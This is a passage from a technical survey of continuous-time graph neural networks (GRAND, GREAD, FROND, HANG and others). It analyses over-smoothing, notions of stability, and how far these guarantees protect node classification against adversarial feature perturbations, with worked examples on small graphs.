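On the three-node path, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2. From the starting values $(1, 0, 0)$, the energy is $\tfrac12 e^{-2t} + \tfrac12 e^{-4t}$, which falls from 1 at time 0 to 0.077 at time 1 and 0.0012 at time 3. Longer paths smooth more slowly. On a ten-node path, $\lambda_2$ is only 0.06, and the slowest pattern still has 70% of its energy at time 3. An attacker can also speed up smoothing on the three-node path by adding an edge between a and c, which raises $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 1.5.

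### When averaging helps and when it harms

Energy can fall without making the classes harder to distinguish, because some of it comes from noise. For example, a large graph with two classes and no short loops might have five neighbours for every node, four of them from the node's own class. The features are +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus independent noise. One round of averaging shrinks the gap between the classes to 60% of its size and the noise to 45%, so the classes become easier to tell apart.

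Further rounds of averaging help less because the values they average already share much of their noise. The ratio of gap to noise is 1.34 times its starting value after one round and after two, 1.23 times after three, 1.07 times after four and 0.91 times after five. Over-smoothing is the later part of this process, when averaging removes class information faster than it removes noise. The energy falls throughout, so it does not show when this part begins.

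The turning point depends on how often neighbours share a class. *GREAD* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 81% of edges in Cora join papers of the same class. In Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages, the share is 22%, so even one round of averaging mostly mixes nodes of different classes.

### Continuous time and stopping time

Chamberlain and colleagues presented GRAND as a way to address over-smoothing and build networks with tens of layers. Continuous time alone does not prevent over-smoothing, since the heat equation drives the energy to zero on every connected graph. Attention does not prevent it either. Chamberlain and colleagues proved that features in GRAND never leave their initial range. The attention scores therefore stay bounded and every softmax weight stays above some positive minimum, and this pulls all connected nodes to a common value.

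On the three-node path, the layered version actually smooths less. Because its outputs keep alternating, its energy stays at 0.5 for ever.

A flow's stopping time limits how much its node features smooth out. A solver can take 100 steps of 0.01 and smooth them no more than one unit of time allows, so a flow can have many layers and little diffusion. The best stopping time varies with the graph and the equation. Choi and colleagues got their best accuracy on Chameleon, another graph of Wikipedia pages, with a stopping time of 1.9.

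### Sources, reactions and oscillators

GRAND++ adds a constant supply of features to the GRAND equation:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}X}{\mathrm{d}t} = (A(X) - I)X + S$$

Only selected nodes, usually the labelled ones, act as sources. In Han and colleagues' form, the row of $S$ for a source node is its initial features minus the average over all sources, and the other rows are zero. The theory behind GRAND++ treats diffusion as a random walk whose final distribution does not depend on its starting point when there is no $S$, but adding $S$ brings the limit close to an interpolation of the source nodes' features. If a and c are the sources on the three-node path, $S$ is $(½, 0, -½)$ and the flow from $(1, 0, 0)$ tends to $(¾, ¼, -¼)$, where the energy is 0.5 instead of 0.

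GRAND++'s source term helps most when labels are scarce. *Unleashing the Potential of Fractional Calculus in Graph Neural Networks with FROND* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists Citeseer accuracies of 59.0% for GRAND++ and 50.1% for GRAND with one label per class, though with standard deviations of 10 and 18 points. With twenty labels per class, the accuracies are 73.5% and 73.0%.

GREAD adds a reaction term $r$, which changes each node's features while diffusion mixes them:

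$$\frac{\mathrm{d}H}{\mathrm{d}t} = -p\,(I - \tilde{A})H + q\, r(H)$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ holds attention weights, and $p$ and $q$ are learned during training. Choi and colleagues tested seven reaction terms, including the Allen–Cahn term $h(1 - h^2)$ from the physics of alloys, which drives positive values towards 1 and negative values towards −1. Suppose two nodes with no other neighbours have the opposite values $h$ and $-h$. Diffusion pulls them together at rate $2p$, and they settle where $h^2 = 1 - 2p/q$. They stop at ±0.71 if $q = 4p$, but if $q$ is below $2p$, diffusion outweighs the reaction and the difference disappears.

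In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced ACMP, which uses the Allen–Cahn term and also lets some neighbours repel each other. They proved that its Dirichlet energy has a strictly positive lower bound.

Choi and colleagues give experimental evidence for GREAD but no theorem. On a synthetic graph of 100 nodes, the energy of GCN and GAT collapsed within five layers, while GREAD's did not collapse over 40. They credit the reaction term with keeping the energy bounded, but it cannot do so for every choice of $p$ and $q$. Their most accurate version uses the term $(\tilde{A} - \tilde{A}^2)H$, which sharpens what diffusion has blurred. If $\tilde{A}$ is constant, adding this term changes the decay rate of a pattern from $\lambda$ under diffusion alone to $\lambda(p - q(1 - \lambda))$. If $p = q = 1$, the new rate is $\lambda^2$, so a pattern with $\lambda = 0.1$ decays ten times more slowly but still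 vanishes. If $q$ exceeds $p$, patterns with small $\lambda$ grow without limit.

This version outperforms GRAND mainly on graphs where neighbouring nodes differ in class. It reached 59.2% on Squirrel, compared with 40.1% for GRAND, but only 88.6% on Cora, compared with 87.4%.

GraphCON uses a second time derivative, so features behave like coupled pendulums:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}^2X}{\mathrm{d}t^2} = \sigma\big(F(X)\big) - \gamma X - \kappa\,\frac{\mathrm{d}X}{\mathrm{d}t}$$

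The function $F$ is a graph network layer, $\gamma$ pulls features back towards zero and $\kappa$ is friction. Rusch and colleagues, who introduced GraphCON in 2022, defined over-smoothing as exponentially fast convergence to a state of zero Dirichlet energy. They showed that such states are not exponentially stable in this model.

The simplest case has $F(X) = AX$, $\gamma = 1$, no friction and no nonlinear function. Each pattern then oscillates as $\cos(\sqrt{\lambda}\,t)$ instead of decaying. On the three-node path, starting from rest, the energy falls from 1 to 0.16 at time 1 and is back up to 0.59 at time 3. Adding friction to this linear case makes the oscillations decay. With $\kappa = 1$, the pattern with $\lambda = 1$ shrinks like $e^{-t/2}$.

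### Fractional memory

FROND changes the time derivative itself. For an order $\beta$ between 0 and 1, Kang and colleagues use the Caputo derivative:

$$D_t^{\beta} f(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(1-\beta)} \int_0^t \frac{f'(\tau)}{(t-\tau)^{\beta}}\,\mathrm{d}\tau$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers. The integral adds up all past rates of change and gives recent ones more weight. As $\beta$ approaches 1, only the present rate counts and the ordinary derivative returns. A FROND model replaces $\mathrm{d}X/\mathrm{d}t$ with this derivative and keeps the right-hand side of an existing flow. The fractional version of GRAND, F-GRAND, is

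$$D_t^{\beta} X(t) = (A(X) - I)X(t)$$

Solving it step by step shows the memory. Write $F(X)$ for the right-hand side and $h$ for the step length. The basic solver computes the state after $k$ steps as

$$X^{(k)} = X^{(0)} + \frac{h^{\beta}}{\Gamma(1+\beta)} \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big[(k-j)^{\beta} - (k-j-1)^{\beta}\big]\, F(X^{(j)})$$

For $\beta = 1$, all weights equal $h$, and the formula reduces to Euler's method. For $\beta = ½$ and $h = 1$, the most recent state has a weight of 1.13, and the three before it have weights of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.30. The weights change at every step, so the solver must keep all earlier states or their rates of change.

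Kang and colleagues explain the linear version using a random walker that sometimes jumps back to earlier positions, which slows its spread. With $\beta = ½$, the walker returns to its previous position with probability ⅛ and to the one before that with probability 1/16.

The eigenvector expansion gives the rate of smoothing. Each factor $e^{-\lambda_k t}$ becomes $E_{\beta}(-\lambda_k t^{\beta})$, where $E_{\beta}$ is the Mittag-Leffler function. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Stable Graph Neural Flow*, define it by a series that becomes the exponential at $\beta = 1$:

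$$E_{\beta}(z) = 1 + \frac{z}{\Gamma(1+\beta)} + \frac{z^2}{\Gamma(1+2\beta)} + \frac{z^3}{\Gamma(1+3\beta)} + \dots$$

The table shows how much remains of the pattern $(1, 0, -1)$ on the three-node path, for which $\lambda = 1$.

| Time | Ordinary flow | Fractional flow, β = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.056 |

The fractional flow smooths faster at first and far more slowly later. Kang and colleagues proved that, for a constant diffusion matrix and $\beta < 1$, the distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to $t^{-\beta}$. This convergence is algebraic, while GRAND's is exponential. With $\beta = 1/2$, waiting a hundred times longer reduces the remaining distance only tenfold. The ordinary flow has the same limit, so FROND delays the loss of differences between node features but does not prevent it.

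(Their version normalises the columns of the adjacency matrix instead of the rows. The eigenvalues are the same, but the limit is proportional to node degree.)

Using past states makes the solver slower. On Cora at time 64, the basic solver took 44 milliseconds, compared with 12 for Euler's method. Using only recent states takes less computation but can reduce accuracy. At time 40, F-GRAND reached 74.9% accuracy with a memory of one state, 83.3% with ten and 84.8% with all forty.

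Cui, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Variable-Order Fractional Differential Equation Networks*, let the order change during the flow:

$$D_t^{\beta(t, X(t))} X(t) = F(X(t)), \qquad 0 < \beta(t, X(t)) \le 1$$

A small neural network computes $\beta$ from the time and the current features, and the solver recomputes the weights on the past at every step. On Cora, the linear variable-order model reached 86.0%, compared with 84.8% for F-GRAND and 83.6% for GRAND. On the citation graph of 169,343 papers, it reached 71.8%, slightly below F-GRAND's 72.6%.

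The proof of algebraic convergence assumes a constant order, so it does not cover this model. Cui and colleagues also tested depth on Disease, a tree-like graph, and reported improvements of 6% at 4 layers, 11% at 32 and 5% at 128. The improvement is about as large at 4 layers as at 128, which suggests that it comes more from a better fit to the data than from reduced over-smoothing. The variable order also gives attackers another target, because altered features can change $\beta$ and therefore the equation.

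### Accuracy at up to 256 layers

Kang and colleagues compared GCN, GAT and the linear versions of GRAND and F-GRAND at depths from 4 to 256 layers. They used fixed training and test splits and the basic solver. The graphs included Cora and the tree-like Airport graph. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Graph | Model | 4 layers | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 81.4 | 15.3 | 19.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
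| Cora | GAT | 81.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Cora | GRAND | 81.3 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 73.4 |
| Cora | F-GRAND | 81.2 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Airport | GRAND | 80.5 | 79.9 | 76.2 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| Airport | F-GRAND | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 94.9 |

Averaging is probably not the main reason GCN and GAT collapse by the eighth layer. GRAND seems to have used steps of 1, so with eight layers it also averaged eight times, and it lost no accuracy on Cora. Unlike GRAND, GCN and GAT have separate weight matrices and nonlinear functions in every layer, and deep stacks of these are hard to train.

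The difference between GRAND and F-GRAND fits the theory, but the comparison gives F-GRAND an advantage. Several of F-GRAND's figures match results that Kang and colleagues report elsewhere for particular values of $\beta$, which suggests that they chose $\beta$ separately for each depth, such as 0.9 at 8 layers and 0.6 at 64 on Cora. A small $\beta$ also means little diffusion. On Airport, $\beta$ appears to have been 0.1 at 64 layers. With that value, the exact equation leaves 38% of a pattern with $\lambda = 1$ at time 64, about as much as the ordinary flow leaves at time 1. A fairer test would also let GRAND stop at an earlier time, using more and shorter steps to get there.

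### Doubts about the measure

In *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025) question whether the Dirichlet energy measures over-smoothing at all. They point out that many earlier studies tracked the energy through the layers of a single deep, untrained network. Zhang and colleagues instead trained GCN and GAT separately at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers, on seven graphs, and compared accuracy with the logarithm of each over-smoothing measure at the last hidden layer.

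The Dirichlet energy had an average correlation of −0.72 with accuracy, and it was usually higher in the deeper, less accurate networks. The correlation would be positive if a fall in energy explained the loss of accuracy. The energy depends on the overall size of the features, so it can rise while the nodes become relatively more alike. Dividing it by the squared size of the features raised the correlation to only 0.40.

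The effective rank did much better, at 0.91. It estimates how many independent directions the features occupy, as $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value's share of the total. A low rank isn't necessarily harmful, since a single direction can separate two classes perfectly. The correlation also doesn't show that the loss of rank causes the errors, because poor training may cause both.

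The energy also has two versions. *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (Bison and Sperduti, 2025) shows that the one based on the normalised Laplacian violates a formal definition of over-smoothing, which requires the measure to be zero when all nodes are identical. On the three-node path, this version is 0.17 for the values $(1, 1, 1)$ and zero for $(1, \sqrt2, 1)$. It can also vanish merely because the features shrink. *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (2025) argues that the energy captures only first-order differences between nodes, and proposes a wider family of measures. Attention-based networks over-smooth by these measures too.

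The criticism limits what the theorems on remedies can establish. A positive lower bound on the energy, as in ACMP, prevents node features from becoming identical, but random features also have high energy. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining differences match the classes, which depends on training.

### Noise and class differences shrink together

When most neighbours share a class, class differences change little across edges and lie mainly in the slowly decaying patterns. Random noise is spread across all patterns, so diffusion removes much of it before the class differences fade. But an attacker can choose a disturbance with the same shape as the class difference. In a linear flow, both then shrink by the same factor, so longer diffusion does not reduce the disturbance relative to the class difference.

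A disturbance that shifts all nodes equally is worse, because diffusion never removes it. Suppose that a and c on the three-node path belong to different classes, with starting values $(1, 0, 0)$, and an attacker raises the initial value of b by 0.1. At time 1, the attack raises c by 12% of the gap between a and c. At time 3, the gap has shrunk to 0.05 and c has risen by the same amount, so c has the value that a would have had without the attack. A classifier with a fixed threshold between the unattacked values of a and c at time 3 would misclassify c.

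The remedies preserve differences between classes, but they can also preserve the attacker's perturbation. If the attacker has reached the source nodes, a source term keeps feeding in corrupted features. An Allen–Cahn term can amplify a small perturbation that moves a feature across zero into a full change of sign. An oscillator without friction never damps the perturbation. FROND's slow convergence delays the decay of both noise and class differences, so showing that it resists attacks requires separate perturbation bounds.

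## Theory of stability when node features are perturbed

When an attacker changes only the node features, the theory compares two solutions of the same equation, one starting from the clean features and one from the attacked features. As before, the theory applies to GRAND-l only if its constant attention weights are computed from the clean features.

### Four notions of stability

An equilibrium of the equation $\mathrm{d}z/\mathrm{d}t = f(z)$ is a state $z_e$ with $f(z_e) = 0$. A solution that starts there stays there. The papers on graph neural flows use four different properties, often under the single word "stable":

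- A system has bounded output if every solution stays below some finite limit. Control engineers call this BIBO stability, for "bounded input, bounded output". Here the input is the starting state.
- An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance $\varepsilon$, there is a distance $\delta$ such that solutions starting within $\delta$ of $z_e$ stay within $\varepsilon$ of it for ever.
- An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and all solutions that start close enough to it also converge to it.
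- A system is contractive if the distance between any two solutions never grows.

Of these stability properties, only contraction compares arbitrary pairs of solutions. Lyapunov stability compares a solution with an equilibrium, and clean data may be far from any equilibrium. Simple equations show how much the properties can differ.

| Equation | Bounded output | Lyapunov-stable equilibrium | Asymptotically stable equilibrium | Contractive |
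|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\dot x = -x$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $\dot x = 0$ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| $\dot x = 1$ | no | none exists | none exists | yes |
| $\dot x = x - x^3$ | yes | yes, at 1 and −1 | yes, at 1 and −1 | no |

In the last row, solutions starting at 0.01 and −0.01 end at 1 and −1, a hundred times as far apart as they began. Every solution is bounded and almost every solution converges to a stable equilibrium, but a tiny change in the starting value can still determine which one.

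### From stability to unchanged predictions

Classifiers need a more specific condition than stability. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (Eliasof, Murari and colleagues, 2023) defines a graph network as $(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2)$-robust if no permitted attack changes the predicted class of any node. A permitted attack can change the feature matrix by at most $\varepsilon_1$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the adjacency matrix by at most $\varepsilon_2$, measured as the sum of absolute changes.

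Two numbers are enough to guarantee this for features. One is the Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{L}$ of the whole network, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The other is a node's margin $m$, the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. A feature change of size $r$ moves the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,\mathcal{L}\,r$, so the prediction cannot change if

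$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\mathcal{L}}$$

A contractive flow contributes a factor of at most 1 to $\mathcal{L}$, and the encoder and decoder contribute the remaining factors. If those are 2 and 3 and the margin is 1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.12.

Shrinking all differences equally does not enlarge this radius, because $\mathcal{L}$ and the margin fall by the same factor.

### What GRAND guarantees

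Chamberlain and colleagues base their stability argument for GRAND on a maximum principle. In one feature channel, let $k$ be the node with the largest value. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}x_k}{\mathrm{d}t} = \sum_j a_{kj}(x_j - x_k) \le 0$$

because no neighbour has a larger value. The smallest value cannot fall, for the same reason, so the features never leave their initial range. This proves bounded output. It also makes every state in which all nodes are equal Lyapunov stable, since nodes that start within $\delta$ of a common value stay within $\delta$ of it.

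If the attention matrix is constant, the principle gives more. The difference between two solutions then obeys the same diffusion equation, so its largest entry never grows. Linear GRAND is therefore contractive when distance means the largest change at any node. (Chamberlain and colleagues argue from eigenvalues instead, which requires a full set of eigenvectors and leaves an unknown constant in the bound.)

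The linear flow need not be contractive in the more usual Euclidean distance. Suppose a hub has 99 neighbours with no other edges, and the flow averages over neighbours with equal weights. If an attacker raises the hub's value by 1, all 100 nodes end up ½ higher. The largest change has halved, but the Euclidean size of the disturbance has grown from 1 to 5. A flow can therefore satisfy a guarantee for individual nodes but violate one for the whole graph, which helps an attacker who wants many small errors.

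For nonlinear GRAND, the maximum principle does not limit the distance between two solutions, because changed features also change the attention weights. Suppose a node with value $v$ has two neighbours held at 1 and −1, which is roughly what happens if each belongs to a large group of similar nodes. With attention scores $s\,v\,x_j$, the softmax gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}v}{\mathrm{d}t} = \tanh(s v) - v$$

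For $s = 3$, small values of $v$ grow at a rate of about 2. Starting values of 0.01 and −0.01 become roughly 0.7 and −0.7 by time 3, and both solutions obey the maximum principle throughout. Because attention gives more weight to similar neighbours, a negligible difference in the starting value determines which of two groups the node joins.

Zhao and colleagues studied a slightly more general equation, $\mathrm{d}X/\mathrm{d}t = (A - \alpha I)X$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives the usual GRAND. They proved the following results.

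| Attention matrix | $\alpha$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the features; rows and columns each add up to 1 | at least 1 | Bounded output, Lyapunov stability |
| Depends on the features; rows and columns each add up to 1 | above 1 | All solutions tend to zero |
| Constant; rows or columns add up to 1 | above 1 | All solutions tend to zero |
| Constant; rows or columns add up to 1; a directed path joins every node to every other | 1 | Bounded output, Lyapunov stability |
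| Constant; columns add up to 1; connected as above and aperiodic | 1 | Perturbations that leave each column sum of $X(0)$ unchanged die out |

The proof for feature-dependent attention tracks the squared length $\lVert X \rVert^2$. An attention matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1 never lengthens a vector, so the squared length changes at a rate of at most $2(1-\alpha)\lVert X \rVert^2$. Ordinary softmax attention normalises only the rows, so these two results do not cover the standard nonlinear model. The maximum principle covers that model, but only for boundedness and for equilibria at which all nodes have the same features.

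The stability results for $\alpha > 1$ look the strongest but are the weakest evidence of robustness. For a constant matrix, the solution is the $\alpha = 1$ solution multiplied by $e^{-(\alpha-1)t}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $t = 3$, this shrinks all features to about 5% of their size under $\alpha = 1$. A decoder with weights about 20 times larger then gives every input, clean or attacked, the same scores as the $\alpha = 1$ model. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 therefore turns a Lyapunov-stable flow into an asymptotically stable one without making it harder to attack.

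### A stable flow that misclassifies

Zhao and colleagues make the same general point with a two-dimensional example:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}x}{\mathrm{d}t} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -5 \end{pmatrix} x, \qquad x(t) = \big(x_1(0)\,e^{-t},\; x_2(0)\,e^{-5t}\big)$$

All solutions tend to the origin and the distance between any two of them shrinks, so the system is asymptotically stable and contractive. Suppose points on the positive $x_2$-axis belong to class 1, and a classifier assigns a point to class 1 if $x_2 > x_1$. The clean point $(0, 1)$ and the attacked point $(0.05, 1)$ both start on the correct side of the decision boundary. At time 1 they have moved to $(0, 0.0067)$ and $(0.018, 0.0067)$, so the classifier now misclassifies the attacked point.

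The perturbation has shrunk to 37% of its original size, but the coordinate that identifies the class has shrunk to 0.7%. Relative to that coordinate, the perturbation has grown from 0.05 to 2.7, a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. With this classifier, the error appears at time 0.75.

According to Zhao and colleagues, every linear classifier misclassifies the attacked point if $t$ is large enough. That holds for a fixed boundary of this kind, but a graph neural flow learns its decoder from the features at the final time $T$. A refitted decoder can use the rule $x_2 > e^{-4T}x_1$, which makes the same decisions as $x_2 > x_1$ did at the start. At time 1 this boundary has a slope of 0.018, and the attacked point is safely above it. The flow is invertible at any finite time, so it distorts the data but loses no information.

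Refitting has practical limits. It requires one weight to be 55 times the other at time 1 and about 160,000 times at time 3, which weight decay discourages by penalising large weights during training. If the two patterns are mixed across coordinates, seven-digit single-precision arithmetic loses the weaker one at around time 4. For the short flows in the experiments, however, the example does not establish that stability causes misclassification.

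A graph version of this problem is harder to avoid, because the decoder applies the same weights to each node separately. In the example, the decoder could stretch one coordinate relative to the other, but on a graph it cannot stretch one pattern across nodes relative to another.

The earlier attack on node b of the path a–b–c, with starting values $(1, 0, 0)$, assumed a fixed threshold between a and c, but refitting the threshold does not stop it. Changing b by $\delta$ shifts both a and c by $\tfrac{\delta}{2}(1 - e^{-2t})$, while the gap between them shrinks as $e^{-t}$. Let the classifier place its threshold halfway between the clean values of a and c at every time. If the attacker may move b in either direction, no other threshold does better. The smallest change to b that causes an error is then

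$$\delta = \frac{e^{-t}}{1 - e^{-2t}}$$

This is 0.43 at time 1 and 0.05 at time 3. The flow is linear, Lyapunov stable and contractive in the largest-entry sense, but attacking b becomes easier as diffusion continues. With several feature channels, a trained encoder could store the class where b's features have little influence, but the stability theorems don't guarantee that it will. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, and this example supports it better than their own.

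### Layers that cannot spread solutions apart

Some designs build contraction into each layer. Eliasof and colleagues update the node features by

$$F^{(l)} = F^{(l-1)} - h\,\mathcal{G}^{\top}\sigma\big(\mathcal{G}F^{(l-1)}W\big)W^{\top}\tilde{K}$$

The operator $\mathcal{G}$ takes differences across edges, $W$ recombines the feature channels, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function. The transposed matrices map the result back from edges to nodes and from recombined channels to the original ones. The matrix $\tilde K$ is symmetric and learned.

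If $\tilde K$ is the identity, the update is a step of gradient descent on a convex function. If the step is short enough, it never moves two points farther apart, so the layer is contractive. A stack of such layers is then also contractive, and combined with a margin, this would give a certified radius for feature changes.

Eliasof and colleagues got better accuracy from another version, in which $W$ is the identity and the model learns $\tilde K$. For this version they claim only that some convex energy does not increase from layer to layer, which constrains each solution separately but does not keep two solutions close. Under $\dot x = -x/(1+x^4)$, for example, the energy $x^2$ always falls, but a solution at 2 moves towards zero faster than one at 2.1, so the gap between them widens. The more accurate version therefore lacks the contraction property that would support a certificate. Their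 main experiments measure accuracy under particular attacks and report no certified radius. Their model also evolves the adjacency matrix, and they give a separate contraction theorem for changed edges.

### Flows with random noise

A bound on the distance between two solutions does not have to involve contraction. In Bergna, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Modeling in Graph Neural Networks via Stochastic Differential Equations*, noise acts on the features throughout the flow:

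$$\mathrm{d}H = F(H, t)\,\mathrm{d}t + G(H, t)\,\mathrm{d}W$$

Here $F$ is a graph network, $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk, and $G$ sets the strength of the noise. If the starting features change by $\varepsilon$, Bergna and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the two solutions satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H(t) - \tilde H(t) \rVert \le \varepsilon\, e^{(L_f + \frac12 L_g^2)\,t}$$

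where $L_f$ and $L_g$ are the Lipschitz constants of $F$ and $G$. The proof subjects both solutions to the same noise and bounds how fast their squared distance can grow.

They present this bound as a robustness guarantee, but it grows exponentially with time. They reply that the flow runs only to time 1. Even then, the factor is 2.7 for $L_f = 1$ and 148 for $L_f = 5$. The bound also doesn't account for whether the flow is stable. For $\dot x = -x$, distances shrink as $e^{-t}$, but the bound grows as $e^t$.

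The noise doesn't contribute to the bound either, because $G$ is constant in practice. This makes $L_g = 0$, and the noise cancels when one solution is subtracted from the other. The result is the standard bound, which holds for any differential equation with a Lipschitz right-hand side, including unstable ones.

The experiments use random noise instead of attacks. Bergna and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test features, with half the features' standard deviation. On Cora, the stochastic model reached 81.0% and an ordinary graph neural ODE reached 82.6%. Without the noise, they reached 80.8% and 82.0%. Noise of this size hurt neither model, so the test cannot be used to distinguish a robust flow from a fragile one.

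### HANG: a learned energy that stays constant

Diffusion makes node features in different classes more similar, so Zhao and colleagues turned to systems that do not settle down. For example, a frictionless pendulum swings forever because its total energy is constant. Hamiltonian mechanics describes such systems using positions $q$, momenta $p$ and an energy function $H(q, p)$. HANG (Hamiltonian graph diffusion) applies this description to node features.

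The model works in four steps:

1. A linear encoder compresses each node's input features, for example to 64 numbers. These form the node's position, and in the implementation its momentum starts with the same values.
2. A small graph network computes one energy for the whole graph from all positions and momenta.
3. The positions and momenta evolve according to Hamilton's equations until time $T$.
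4. The classifier reads the final positions $q(T)$ and discards the momenta.

The energy network has two graph convolutions, $g_1$ and $g_2$, with a tanh function between them:

$$H_{\text{net}}(q, p) = \big\lVert\, g_2\big(\tanh(g_1(q, p))\big) \big\rVert_2$$

The second convolution produces one number per node, and the norm combines these into a single energy. Hamilton's equations then give the flow:

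$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H_{\text{net}}}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H_{\text{net}}}{\partial q}$$

Training adjusts the weights of the energy network, and differentiating the energy gives the equation of motion. This differentiation makes HANG slow. A forward pass on Cora took 17.2 milliseconds, compared with 2.3 for GRAND. Differentiation also makes each node's update depend on more distant nodes. The energy at one node depends on nodes up to two edges away, and its derivative links nodes up to four edges apart. The norm adds a weak dependence on the whole graph.

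Energy conservation takes one line to prove. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}H}{\mathrm{d}t} = \sum_i \left( \frac{\partial H}{\partial q_i}\,\dot q_i + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p_i}\,\dot p_i \right) = \sum_i \left( \frac{\partial H}{\partial q_i}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p_i} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q_i} \right) = 0$$

This holds for any differentiable energy, trained or not, as long as the solution is exact; Euler's method conserves the energy only approximately.

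Zhao and colleagues also conclude that HANG's output is bounded. Their theorem requires the energy to grow without limit as $q$ and $p$ do, since conservation of energy then rules out unbounded solutions. HANG's energy does not meet this condition, because tanh only takes values between −1 and 1. For fixed weights, the energy therefore has an upper limit however large the features become.

In the simple case of a single node with $H = |\tanh p|$, the momentum stays constant, and for $p = 1$ the position increases by 0.42 per unit of time without limit. Features can grow at most linearly because the derivatives of the energy network are bounded. This bound, rather than conservation of energy, keeps the features finite over the three time units in the experiments.

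### Does conservation limit sensitivity?

Zhao and colleagues give an informal argument for HANG's robustness. The momentum acts as the change in features from layer to layer, so keeping the energy constant constrains both the features and their changes. Because attacks are usually local and the energy is global, they expect the system to absorb a local disturbance. They also expect the energy of each node's features to persist, which would keep different classes apart.

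Energy conservation keeps each solution's energy constant over time, but it doesn't relate a clean solution to an attacked one. Perturbing the node features usually changes the initial energy, and the flow then conserves whatever value it started with.

Energy conservation is also a very weak constraint. On Cora with 64 features per node, positions and momenta together make up 346,624 numbers, and conservation imposes one equation on them. It doesn't keep energy at a particular node either. Two pendulums joined by a spring have a constant total energy, for example, but energy passes back and forth between them.

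Two solutions can separate exponentially even when both conserve energy and have the same energy. For example, if the energy is $H = p^2/2 - q^2/2$, Hamilton's equations are $\dot q = p$ and $\dot p = q$. If position and momentum start equal, as in HANG, the solution is $q(t) = q(0)\,e^t$. A solution starting at 0 stays there, while one starting at 0.01 reaches 0.2 at time 3 and 1.5 at time 5, although both have exactly zero energy throughout.

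HANG's energy cannot be negative, but the same exponential separation can still occur. For example, trajectories separate exponentially near $q = 0$ under the nonnegative energy $H = p^2/2 + (q^2 - 1)^2/4$. Starting at $q = p = 0.01$ leads to a position of about 1.2 at time 5, and starting at $q = p = -0.01$ leads to about −1.2.

No Hamiltonian flow can shrink all perturbations, whatever energy is chosen. Hamiltonian flows preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta, and if a flow shrinks one small perturbation by some factor, it stretches another by the same factor. At best, a flow leaves all distances unchanged, as with $H = (q^2 + p^2)/2$, where the state moves around a circle.

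The same property also prevents HANG's full state from collapsing to a point, whereas diffusion collapses over long times. The classifier is not fully protected, because it uses only positions. In the circular example with $p(0) = q(0)$, the position is $q(0)(\cos t + \sin t)$. At $t \approx 2.36$ this is zero for every starting value, so all classes coincide in position even though every distance in the full state is preserved.

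A flow with this conservation property can therefore be robust, but the property does not guarantee robustness. The weights determine whether the trained energy amplifies or preserves perturbations, and no theorem by Zhao and colleagues restricts those weights.

### HANG-quad and the bottom of a valley

The second version, HANG-quad, adds Lyapunov stability. It splits the energy into a kinetic part and a potential part:

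$$H = \sum_k p_k^{\top}\big(A_G A_G^{\top} + \sigma I\big)p_k + U(q), \qquad U(q) = \big\lVert \sin\big(g_{\text{gat}}(q)\big) \big\rVert_2$$

The matrix $A_G$ contains adjacency or attention weights, and the small positive number $\sigma$ ensures that any nonzero momentum contributes positive energy. The potential $U$ consists of one graph attention layer, a sine and a norm.

By the classical Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem, a state of rest at a strict local minimum of $U$ is Lyapunov stable. This follows from conservation of energy, as a ball in a valley illustrates. Every point on the valley's rim, at distance $\varepsilon$ from the bottom, has an energy above some level $E$. A ball that starts close enough to the bottom, and slowly enough, has less energy than $E$. Since its energy never rises, it never reaches the rim.

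Zhao and colleagues chose the sine to give the potential many minima. With a potential such as $\lVert q \rVert$, which has only one, a stable model would again not necessarily separate the classes. They note that using the sine restricts the form of the energy and may limit what the model can learn.

The theorem applies to the trained model only under further conditions:

- The minimum must be strict. If some change of $q$ leaves the attention layer's output the same, the valley has a flat floor in that direction, and features can drift along it.
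- The version of the theorem in the paper asks for a quadratic minimum. An unsquared norm has a V-shaped one where it reaches zero. The energy argument still works there, but the theorem as stated does not cover it.
- The data must start near the bottom of a valley with little momentum. In HANG the momentum starts equal to the position, so nodes with large features also start fast.

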